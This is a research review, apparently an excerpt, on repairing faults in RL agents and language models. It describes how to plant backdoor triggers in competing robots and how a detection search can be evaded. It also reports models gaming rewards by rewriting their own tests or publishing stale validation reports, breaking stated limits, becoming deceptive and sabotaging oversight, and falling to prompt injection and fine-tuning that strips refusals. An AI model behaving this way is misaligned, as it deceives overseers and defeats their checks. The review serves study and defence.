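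The other gap is a lack of diverse opponents in training. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and weaknesses. If neither side can attack a loop, training doesn't penalize misjudging one. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents instead.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such methods on the fighting game Street Fighter. Most agents that had trained against other agents were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. But a new opponent trained with PPO eventually beat each of them in more than half of its games. Training against a varied population helped, but that population did not include every strategy that could beat the agents.

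Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of loop positions it once misjudged, thanks to further hand-made examples. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough loop with the right combination of features can fool the network. That assessment rests on known positions and doesn't give a win rate for an attacker trained against a 2026 network.

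### Planted triggers

The loop weakness arose by accident. A planted trigger is an even harder test of a repair, because someone designed it to stay hidden in ordinary use.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted triggers in simulated robots that compete in pairs, for instance by racing to opposite finish lines or wrestling. In their scenario, a user obtains a finished policy from a dishonest developer. The trigger is something the opponent does, such as standing still for a moment at the start of the match. The researchers planted it in three steps:

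1. Train a policy to lose as fast as possible, by reversing the usual reward and adding a penalty for every time step.
2. Record matches in which a robot plays normally until it sees the trigger, then switches to the losing policy.
3. Train one network to imitate the recordings. The network has a memory, so it can go on losing after the opponent has stopped giving the signal.

The finished robot played about as well as a clean one until its opponent gave the signal. Wang and colleagues then tried the most obvious repair, fine-tuning it on 1,000 normal matches. The table shows how often the robot won.

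| Game | No trigger | Trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race, two-legged robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Blocking a runner | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo wrestling | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning restored more than half of the lost wins in two games and about a fifth in another. In the race between two-legged robots, it reduced wins further, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Training for another 500 passes through the data changed the win rates by no more than about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because normal matches strengthen the winning behaviour but almost never contain the trigger, so the robot has no opportunity to unlearn its response. The same is true of a warehouse cart whose planted trigger is a sticker on the floor.

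### Searching for the trigger

A developer who suspects a planted fault doesn't know what sets it off. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, train a second agent to find out. It plays against the suspect robot, whose policy stays frozen, and earns reward when the robot does badly. It acts for N steps, then stands still for 50 more while the program watches what happens to the robot. Its objective is to maximise

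−Σ γᵗ · R(t) + γᴺ · B, with the sum over t = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

where R(t) is the suspect robot's reward at step t. B is +1,000 if the robot then collapses and −1,000 if it does not. For two-legged robots, collapsing means falling over. For four-legged ones, it means earning far less than in 500 runs against an opponent that does nothing. The waiting period matters because a triggered robot takes time to fail. When the researchers shortened it, they detected fewer of the planted triggers.

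The search can miss a trigger from a single random start, so Guo and colleagues ran it from 500. They tested 50 tampered robots and 50 clean ones for each type of robot and game. The search found a trigger in every tampered robot and in none of the clean ones. In the hardest cases, about 11.6 per cent of starts led to a trigger. If starts succeed independently at that rate, three would catch about 31 per cent of such robots, and it would take 38 to catch 99 per cent.

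To repair the robot, Guo and colleagues take the matches in which it collapsed and look for actions that would have earned more reward from the same states. They then train it to imitate these corrected matches, mixed with normal ones so that it keeps its usual play. The repair takes about two hours. In every game, the repaired robot's win rate was at least 3 percentage points higher than that of a robot fine-tuned on the same number of normal matches.

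The search sometimes found triggers that looked quite different from the real one but had the same effect. Guo and colleagues trained the robot on the triggers they had found, then tested it against an opponent that used the real one. The improvement therefore carried over to at least one trigger the repair had not used. But the researchers do not report searching for triggers again after the repair, so others might still have worked.

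The tests included an attacker who knows about the search. This attacker trains the robot to fail more gently and keeps adjusting until the search finds nothing. The attacker avoided detection in all four games, but the trigger became at least 19.6 per cent less effective, and the robot took 14 to 59 per cent longer to fail. The search also relies on the fault lowering the robot's reward. If the sticker made the cart deliver its parcel and then photograph the packing desk, the search would miss the fault.

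### Testing a repair with a fresh search

In both cases, the developer should test the repair by freezing the agent and running a new search for failures. Retesting the agent on old failures can't show how it will handle new ones. The May 2024 version of KataGo passed the old tests almost perfectly but lost three-quarters of its games against a new attacker.

The starting point of a search affects which failures it finds. An attacker adapted from an old one quickly finds close variants of a known failure, such as the oblong loop. The gift attacker started from an early version that had not yet learned to use loops, and it found a different failure. Several searches from different starting points therefore reveal more than one long search, and at least one should not depend on anything used in the repair.

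Tseng and colleagues propose a way to measure the result. For a policy π, they define

C_p(π) = the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the attacker may use no more computation per move than π does. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on this quantity. Fresh attacker A, which took 1,401 GPU-days to train and won 81 per cent of games, shows that C₀.₁₉ is at most 1,401 GPU-days for the ninth version at 512 steps. A failed attack provides no lower limit, because a different attacker might have succeeded with less. The measure can therefore show that a repair is weak but can't prove that it is strong.

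A developer should also state what the attacker's computation is compared with. Fresh attacker A used 5 per cent as much computation as the ninth version, but the ninth version's total includes KataGo's original training. The repair alone, meaning the nine rounds of defence and all the attackers they needed, took about 6,600 GPU-days, and attacker A used about 21 per cent as much.

Searching for new attacks takes a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a less computationally demanding way to find varied attacks might eventually make it possible to train against enough of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly and keeps a varied collection of them,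 without training an attacker. This is much faster, but the situations it finds already put the agent in difficulty, and an opponent would still have to bring them about.

### What a partial repair is worth

A repair that leaves some failures in place may still make them harder to find, as Tseng and colleagues accept. None of their defences made attacks impossible, but beating the ninth version at high search settings took much more effort than beating the original KataGo. The original attacker quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at 4,096 search steps, but both fresh attackers stopped improving before they won 6 per cent of games against the ninth version at that setting.

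The repair gave little protection at low search settings. After about 500 GPU-days of training, fresh attacker A was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 search steps, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unrepaired program. Others can also adapt a successful attacker with little compute; doing so against the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learns to get around the refusals. The researchers then attacked the finished model with three methods that adapt to their target. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, much as the second model does, while GCG searches for strings that need not make sense.

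| Attack | Success against the original model | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The training protected the model against attack methods not used in training, which is more than the Go defences achieved at low search. The protection was weakest against GCG, the method least like the training attacks. Another defence, Self-RedTeam, did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4 per cent, but much worse against the other two methods.

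The value of a partial repair depends on whether anyone is looking for the remaining failures. Suppose a fallen pallet can lie in 1,000 equally likely positions, and the warehouse cart used to crash at every one. After a repair, it crashes at only 10. If pallets fall at random, the repair prevents 99 per cent of the crashes. But a saboteur who tries positions without repeating any will need an average of 91 attempts, instead of one, to find a position that still causes a crash, and can then cause a crash every time by reusing it.

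## What if the reward taught the fault?

KataGo loses the game when it misjudges a loop, so training on loop positions improves its policy. But if the reward favors the fault, more training in the situations where it occurs makes it worse. The warehouse cart is rewarded for passing one parcel back and forth under the scanner, so starting more episodes at the packing desk would strengthen that habit faster.

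The fault can spread even if it earns only slightly more reward than correct behaviour. Suppose a language model steers the cart, and its instructions forbid it to use a staff corridor. The best delivery by the permitted route earns 0.7, and a delivery through the corridor earns 0.9. If two of eight attempts use the corridor and the rest take the best permitted route, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.087. GRPO then gives each corridor attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each permitted one −0.58. Two deliveries and six crashes would give the same values, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Training therefore favours the corridor over the permitted route as strongly as it would favour delivering over crashing.

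The reward can hide the fault because it rises as the fault spreads. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a reward that added points for correct answers to points for desirable behaviour. By step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Changing the weights of these components only moved the problem elsewhere. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each of two good habits earns 0.3. A wrong answer that shows both habits earns 0.6, and if the developer cuts the points for one habit, the agent can still earn points for the other. The guide's remedy is to reward the habits only when the answer is correct, so that a wrong answer earns nothing.

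An agent can also seem to give up a fault before it has learned to earn reward from it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two coding models earned most of their reward by passing a set of tests, and they had permission to edit the function that ran those tests. In many early attempts, the models tried to rewrite the function and failed. After about step 10 they turned to real solutions, but from about step 25 they rewrote the tests successfully. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

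*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward when it encourages the wrong behavior, and fixing the environment when the agent exploits a bug. The coding models' developers could remove the models' permission to edit the tests, and the cart's developers could make the scanner count each parcel once. Neither change alters the policy. If the cart still passes the same parcel repeatedly under the corrected scanner in every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward, and GRPO can't improve the policy until an attempt does better.

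### When breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studies conflicts between a reward and a rule by building them into tasks on purpose. An agent can complete each task within the rules, but some run that breaks them earns more than any run that keeps them:

max V(τ) over compliant runs < max V(τ) over violating runs,

where V is the task reward measured from a fixed baseline. Shen confirms this for each task by carrying out a compliant run and a violating one. The violating run must earn more than an upper limit on what any compliant run could earn. A violation by the trained agent counts as profitable if it passes the same test.

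In the API task, the agent completes computing jobs on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but its tools let it send more. The extra requests complete real jobs, so the reward measures useful work correctly and leaves out only the limit. In the Validation task, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. It can raise its score by publishing an old passing report, whether or not the software works.

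Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on these rewards. In the Validation task, the model broke the rules in 1 of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 afterwards. Its reported score approached the maximum, but it repaired less software. In the API task, the model did more real work but also broke the rules more often, so a test of the work's quality would have shown only improvement.

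Reducing the share of training tasks with a conflict delayed the fault but did not prevent it. When a quarter of the tasks had a conflict, 18.8 per cent of attempts at the API task contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3 per cent when every task had one. But in a separate, longer run with the same one-quarter share, the rate reached 97.9 per cent after 128 updates.

### How large the penalty must be

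The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any run that breaks a rule. The best compliant run then earns more than the best violating run exactly when

λ > V_s − V_c,

where V_s is the highest reward available with a violation and V_c the highest without one. For the cart, the penalty has to exceed 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

A penalty that is too small may achieve nothing. With a penalty of 0.1, corridor deliveries earn 0.8 and permitted ones earn 0.7. If two of eight attempts use the corridor, their advantage is +1.73, the same as without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.3, corridor deliveries earn 0.6 and their advantage becomes −1.73.

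The condition compares the best possible compliant run with the best possible violating run, but a real agent may be much worse at one kind than the other. If the cart has practised only the corridor, it might earn 0.3 by the permitted route. It would then still earn more in the corridor after a penalty of 0.3, although that penalty is large enough in theory. Shen used a penalty of 1, which can be far larger than the gap between the two kinds of run. In one task for which the paper gives figures, the best compliant run earns 0.87 and a violating run earns 0.91.

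A run also keeps its penalty if the agent later corrects the violation. If an agent publishes an outdated report and then replaces it, the program still records a violation. Otherwise the agent could benefit from breaking the rule and then correct the result before the final check.

### Training with the penalty from the start

Shen first tested prevention by training one copy of the original model on the task reward alone and another on the same reward with the penalty. The table shows their results on 48 attempts at API tasks with a limited allowance and 48 attempts at the same tasks with a larger one. Work is shown as a share of the total available.

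| Measure | Original model | Task reward alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, limited allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation, limited allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Task completed without a violation, limited allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, limited allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

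Under the limited allowance, the penalised model did less work than the other trained model, because much of the other model's extra work broke the limit. When the allowance grew, the penalised model used the additional requests and did nearly as much work as the other. It had therefore learned to follow the stated limit, rather than simply to send fewer requests. No profitable violations occurred in 48 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

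The improvement carried over well to similar tasks. On 24 new API tasks with different allowances and wordings, the penalised model committed 1 profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained on task reward alone. When each account had its own limit, a rule absent from training, the counts were 3 and 75 out of 96.

The improvements were smaller on less similar tasks. In one set, the owner changed the rules for test reports and approvals partway through the work. The penalised model completed 89.1 per cent of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for the other trained model and 67.2 per cent for the original. When the tasks also included changing permissions to use an outside service, the figures were 56.3, 45.3 and 42.2 per cent respectively. Another model learned from the penalty only in the Validation task. When Shen tested it on dividing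 a budget between periods, it broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts, the same number as the original model.

### Continuing from a spoiled agent

Repair starts from an agent that has already learned to break the rules. Shen took one such agent and continued training two copies, one on the task reward alone and the other with the penalty added. The table counts attempts with any violation, profitable or not. In Allocation, the agent must divide a limited budget between periods, and Workshop is the same problem in a different setting.

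| Task | Violations, task reward alone | Violations, with the penalty | Permitted work, task reward alone | Permitted work, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 44 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Allocation | 43 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| Workshop | 46 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The penalty reduced violations by about a quarter and did little or no harm to permitted work, but the repaired agent still broke the limit in 71 per cent of its API attempts. On a different selection of tasks, the original model had broken it in 27 per cent, and the model trained with the penalty from the start in 8 per cent. Profitable violations also fell on both API and Allocation, but Shen gives only curves for these, not counts.

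GRPO's comparison within groups may explain part of the difference. If all eight attempts at a task break the rule, the penalty cancels out of every advantage. The attempts still differ in task reward, so training keeps reinforcing the highest-scoring violation. An agent that breaks the rule in 44 of 48 attempts would produce such a group about half the time (0.917⁸ = 0.50). The original model, which breaks it in 27 per cent of attempts, would do so about 3 times in 100,000. Shen does not test this explanation. If it is right, a developer could improve the repair by starting some episodes from states in which the agent is likely to comply, or by adding demonstrations of compliance.

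A developer who still has a version of the agent from before the fault may therefore get better results by returning to it and training with the penalty. The agent would lose anything useful it had learned since then. Shen did not compare the two options with equal amounts of training.

### Violations that the check misses

A penalty can act only on what the developer detects. If a check catches each violation with probability q, the average penalty is qλ, and the condition becomes

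λ > (V_s − V_c) / q.

With a gap of 0.2 and a check that catches a violation one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 2. This holds only if the check is equally likely to catch every violation. If only one of two corridors has a camera, no penalty will discourage the cart from using the other. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports this result in language models. When the researchers penalised only the forms of reward hacking they could detect, the models ended up with a high rate of the other forms.

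A developer can instead try to work out what the agent has been pursuing. *IR³* (2026) estimates a reward function that would explain a trained language model's behaviour and splits it into a legitimate part, R_clean, and a part that reflects hacking, R_hack. One version of the repair fine-tunes the model on R_clean alone. Another uses

R_clean − η · R_hack,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A further version limits R_hack to a ceiling, typically 10 to 20 per cent of its original average, and raises the penalty automatically whenever the model exceeds it. The method that uses R_clean alone also includes a KL penalty, which protects the model's other abilities but also holds it to the faulty policy.

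### Correcting a reward by comparing behaviour

People can often recognise bad behaviour even if they cannot write a reward that rules it out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the flawed reward and learn a correction g from comparisons:

repaired reward = original reward + g

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), needs a reference policy, which might come from a few demonstrations or simple rules and need not perform well. It repeats four steps:

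1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each pair.
4. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.

The method assumes that people choose trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the trajectories' true returns and σ turns their difference into a probability. It fits g by making the observed choices likely under the repaired reward.

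Many corrections would fit the same answers. Suppose the original reward gives 50 to a cart that keeps scanning one parcel and 10 to a cart that makes an ordinary delivery, and a person prefers the delivery. The correction could add more than 40 to the delivery or subtract more than 40 from the repeated scanning. PBRR favours subtraction. It minimises

L_pref + λ₁ · L₊ + λ₂ · L₋,

where L_pref measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the answers. L₊ is the average of g² over pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, which discourages changes where none are needed. L₋ is the average of g² over the preferred trajectories in pairs it ranked wrongly, so that the correction falls mainly on the worse trajectory. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

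This choice matters because the reference policy may be mediocre. In one experiment, an agent had to water tomatoes on a grid, and the reference policy watered only three of them. Without the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The new agent went to the same three tomatoes and did not explore the rest of the grid.

The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks with known flaws in their rewards.

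| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent learned | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Favours low treatment costs | Cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Measures average speed | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that others cannot join | 361 |
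| Tomato watering | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Staying at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

In all four tasks, PBRR produced policies that outperformed the reference policy. In every task except traffic, it also significantly outperformed each alternative, including methods that learned a whole reward from comparisons, in at least one round. It worked about as well with a random reference policy. It failed on the tomato task when the researchers replaced the original reward with a random one, because there was no longer a mostly correct reward to repair.

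A program generated all the answers from the true reward, adding some random errors. Performance on the tomato task fell when the researchers made the answers much noisier, so that the program's accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90 per cent of the time dropped to 75 per cent. Real people might also struggle to compare thousands of lockdown policies.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the repaired rewards to train new policies for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. PBRR corrects the reward only for behaviour that people have had a chance to compare, and with longer training the policy may have found new ways to exploit the remaining errors. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair. A developer who needs more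 training could collect further comparisons during it.

These experiments repair the reward more than the agent. In each round, training restarted from the reference policy's parameters, or from random ones in the tomato task. The experiments therefore do not show whether an agent that had already learned to block the slip road would stop after further training with the corrected reward.

### When the reward cannot separate two goals

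A reward can be correct and still fail to distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, as with the agent that collected shields. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to repair this kind of fault with advice from a language model. Their agent controls a mouse in a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. In training, the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner, so the agent may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In testing, the cheese can be anywhere.

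The researchers paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4's responses noted that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. The researchers then recorded 158 of the agent's attempts at mazes with the cheese in random places. They made 1,800 pairs from these attempts and asked GPT-4 which attempt in each pair was better. Because GPT-4 tended to favour the second attempt, they asked about every pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it in place of the original reward for the last third of training.

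The researchers used the new mazes only to produce the comparisons, not to train the agent. Training it there with the original reward would have been simpler, but they wanted a method for cases where a developer cannot change the training environment or calculate the reward in a new one.

How well the repair worked depended on how much the cheese moved during training, which the researchers varied by changing the size of the region where it could appear. For seven region sizes, the repaired agent earned more reward in the test than an agent trained throughout on the original reward, and for three it earned about the same. The largest gain came at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same behaviour in every training maze, so even a perfect reward model would have rewarded both equally. With large regions, the original agent had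 already learned to look for the cheese, so there was less to repair.

GPT-4 did not need to be good at solving mazes to give useful feedback. It solved only 10 per cent of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer, but correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases. Half of those paths reached it, so guessing would have been right about 50 times. When the reward model scored one attempt clearly above another, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95 per cent of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. Mixing the model's reward equally with the original reward removed the benefit in regions smaller than size 4, where the model's occasional penalties were too weak to matter.

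### Reversing a broad change in behaviour

Training on a narrow fault can change how a language model behaves in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. When someone needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers measured such behaviour with 44 questions, counting answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

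A small amount of good data reversed most of the change. Fine-tuning the model that had learned insecure code on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, left a single ambiguous answer, or 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good data had therefore suppressed the general misbehaviour more completely than the specific fault that caused it. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

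Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the spread and the quick recovery. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with morally questionable characters in its original training text. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing character more prominent, a change that a few good examples could undo.

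Two differences may explain why this repair was easy while the violations in Shen's experiments were hard to remove. GPT-4o's malicious answers were a side effect that no training example had directly taught, whereas Shen's agent had practised a skill that earned reward. GPT-4o was also repaired with examples of what to write, while Shen's agent had to produce compliant attempts by itself before the penalty could favour them.

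Reinforcement learning can cause broad misbehaviour too. When the researchers rewarded another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. But the model they repaired had learned its fault from supervised examples, so the repair experiment does not show that a fault taught by a reward would disappear as quickly. They caution that light fine-tuning may not work for other kinds of misalignment. A model they had trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, even though it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Those questions therefore could not have shown whether an attempt to repair this model had failed.

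### Learning from corrected failures

An agent may be able to correct a mistake after seeing it, even if it seldom avoids the mistake at first. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, use this to make training data without human experts or a stronger model. Their method, FATE, repairs language-model agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker or agree to harmful requests:

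1. Run the agent on a set of tasks and collect its failures.
2. Show the same agent each task, its failed attempt and feedback on what went wrong, and ask for several corrected attempts.
3. Reset the environment, carry out each correction and score the result.
4. Fine-tune the agent on the best corrections, then train it further by reinforcement learning on the scores.
5. Repeat with the updated agent.

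The scores cover security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusals, and valid use of tools. A single safety score would reward an agent for refusing everything, so FATE first discards corrections that fall below a minimum on any of the last three. It then removes any correction that another one matches or beats on every score and beats on at least one. To choose among the rest, it calculates

Σ w_m z_m − λ · max w_m(1 − z_m),

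where z_m is the score on objective m and w_m its weight. Suppose the weights are all 1/4 and λ = 1. Corrections with scores of (1, 0.8, 1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1, 1) have the same average, 0.95. The formula subtracts 0.05 from the first for its worst score and 0.025 from the second, so the more balanced correction wins.

The researchers tested each agent on tasks excluded from training. AgentDojo contains ordinary tasks in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after two rounds of FATE. Tool Filter restricts the tools available to the unchanged agent, and Reflexion has that agent write notes on its past failures. The researchers did not test Tool Filter on AgentHarm.

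| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Tool Filter | 55.2% | 31.2% | Not tested |
| Reflexion | 67.4% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

FATE's clearest gains were on harmful requests and on completing tasks under attack. Yin and colleagues write in their summary that it reduced successful attacks by 33.5 per cent compared with strong alternatives, but that figure matches the reduction relative to the original agent. The difference between FATE and Tool Filter was 1.2 percentage points, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FATE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 68.4 to 38.4 per cent.

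The method needed to carry out and score the agent's proposed corrections, because many of them were unsafe or incomplete. Without this step, attacks succeeded 62.1 per cent of the time and the agent obeyed 28.1 per cent of harmful requests. Compared with the full method, rewarding only safety in the reinforcement-learning stage barely changed the attack success rate, at 55.2 per cent, but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 39.2 to 28.6 per cent.

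## Does a repair survive ordinary further training?

Developers usually keep training an agent after they repair it, perhaps to make it more helpful or to teach it mathematics or programming. This training doesn't reward the old fault, but it may not reward the corrected behavior either, so the agent can forget the repair as it can forget any other ability.

### Harmless training that weakened refusals

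The first evidence came from chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, undid this safety training. They also found that harmless examples weakened refusals, though less severely. Later studies repeatedly found the same.

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how the damage grows as training continues. They fine-tuned three chat models on either school mathematics or database queries, then gave them malicious requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the models answered.

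| Model and new skill | Before | After 5 passes through the data | After 10 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 |

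The code examples did more harm than the mathematics in all three models, and the damage was still growing after 20 passes. However, the models learned by copying given answers, which usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts.

### A safety gain that lasted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected the same pattern in agents that use tools. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. Most requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say what the new dose should be.

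Another language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. One agent guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, which earned 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same agent asked the user for the dose and earned 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. An agent that first uses its tools to find a safe course of action and then carries it out can score 3 on both.

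Plaut tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had already given them safety training, but all four scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore had to teach them safe behaviour before testing whether later training would spoil it.

The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of better and worse attempts. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. For each pair, DPO minimises

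−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))]).

Here y₊ is the better attempt and y₋ the worse one, π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model at the start of the current stage, and σ converts a number into a probability. The loss falls as the better attempt becomes more likely relative to the worse one. A smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref.

Plaut compared three versions of each model. The first, S, learned only from the safety pairs. The second, S,H, learned from the safety pairs and then from the helpfulness pairs. The third, H, learned only from the helpfulness pairs. Training used 72 of the tasks and testing used the other 72. A different model scored the tests, so an agent could not succeed by learning one scorer's quirks.

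The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)].

If S scores 2.50 for safety, H scores 1.25, and S,H scores 2.30, persistence is 1.05/1.25 = 0.84. A value of 1 would mean the helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 would mean the earlier safety training made no difference to the final safety score.

This formula compares the repaired agent with one trained only for helpfulness, while the warehouse cart's measure compares it with the agent before the repair. If the original model scored 1.50, the cart's measure would give (2.30 − 1.50)/(2.50 − 1.50) = 0.80. Plaut avoided using the original model as a baseline because its score reflects its developers' decisions, not the effects of the new training.

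On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain persisted at each value of β, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 79 to 90 per cent at β = 0.05 and 76 to 94 per cent at β = 0.1. Plaut also reversed the order to measure how much of a helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

| Model | Safety gain kept, β = 0.05 | Safety gain kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness gain kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness gain kept, β = 0.1 |
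|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Safety training therefore erased almost all of an earlier helpfulness gain, while helpfulness training erased little of an earlier safety gain. The penalty for moving away from π_ref cannot explain this difference, because it applied equally to both stages.

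Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. Weak training would have changed an already safe agent very little, and safety training would easily have overridden it, which is the pattern in the table. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

Agents that learned safety first also remained less helpful than agents trained only for helpfulness. Across all the training configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a downward-sloping line that accounts for 77 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once gave a result on the same line, although the training data included attempts by models such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both. This may be due to a lack of data, since the combined training had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the scorer, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate goal.

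### Why the agents differed from the chat models

In the chat studies, safety meant refusing. A refusal is unhelpful by most measures, so training a model to be more helpful can directly reduce refusals. In ToolEmu, an agent that asks a sensible question before acting is safe and still scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. Plaut suggests that safety training may have led the agents to behaviour that was already close to the most helpful among similar behaviours, in which case later training would do little to change it.

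The choice of tasks may also have helped. Both stages of Plaut's training used the same 72 tasks, so during the helpfulness training the agent kept encountering situations in which it had learned to be careful. By contrast, when a chat model trains on school mathematics, its data contains no malicious requests or examples of when to refuse.

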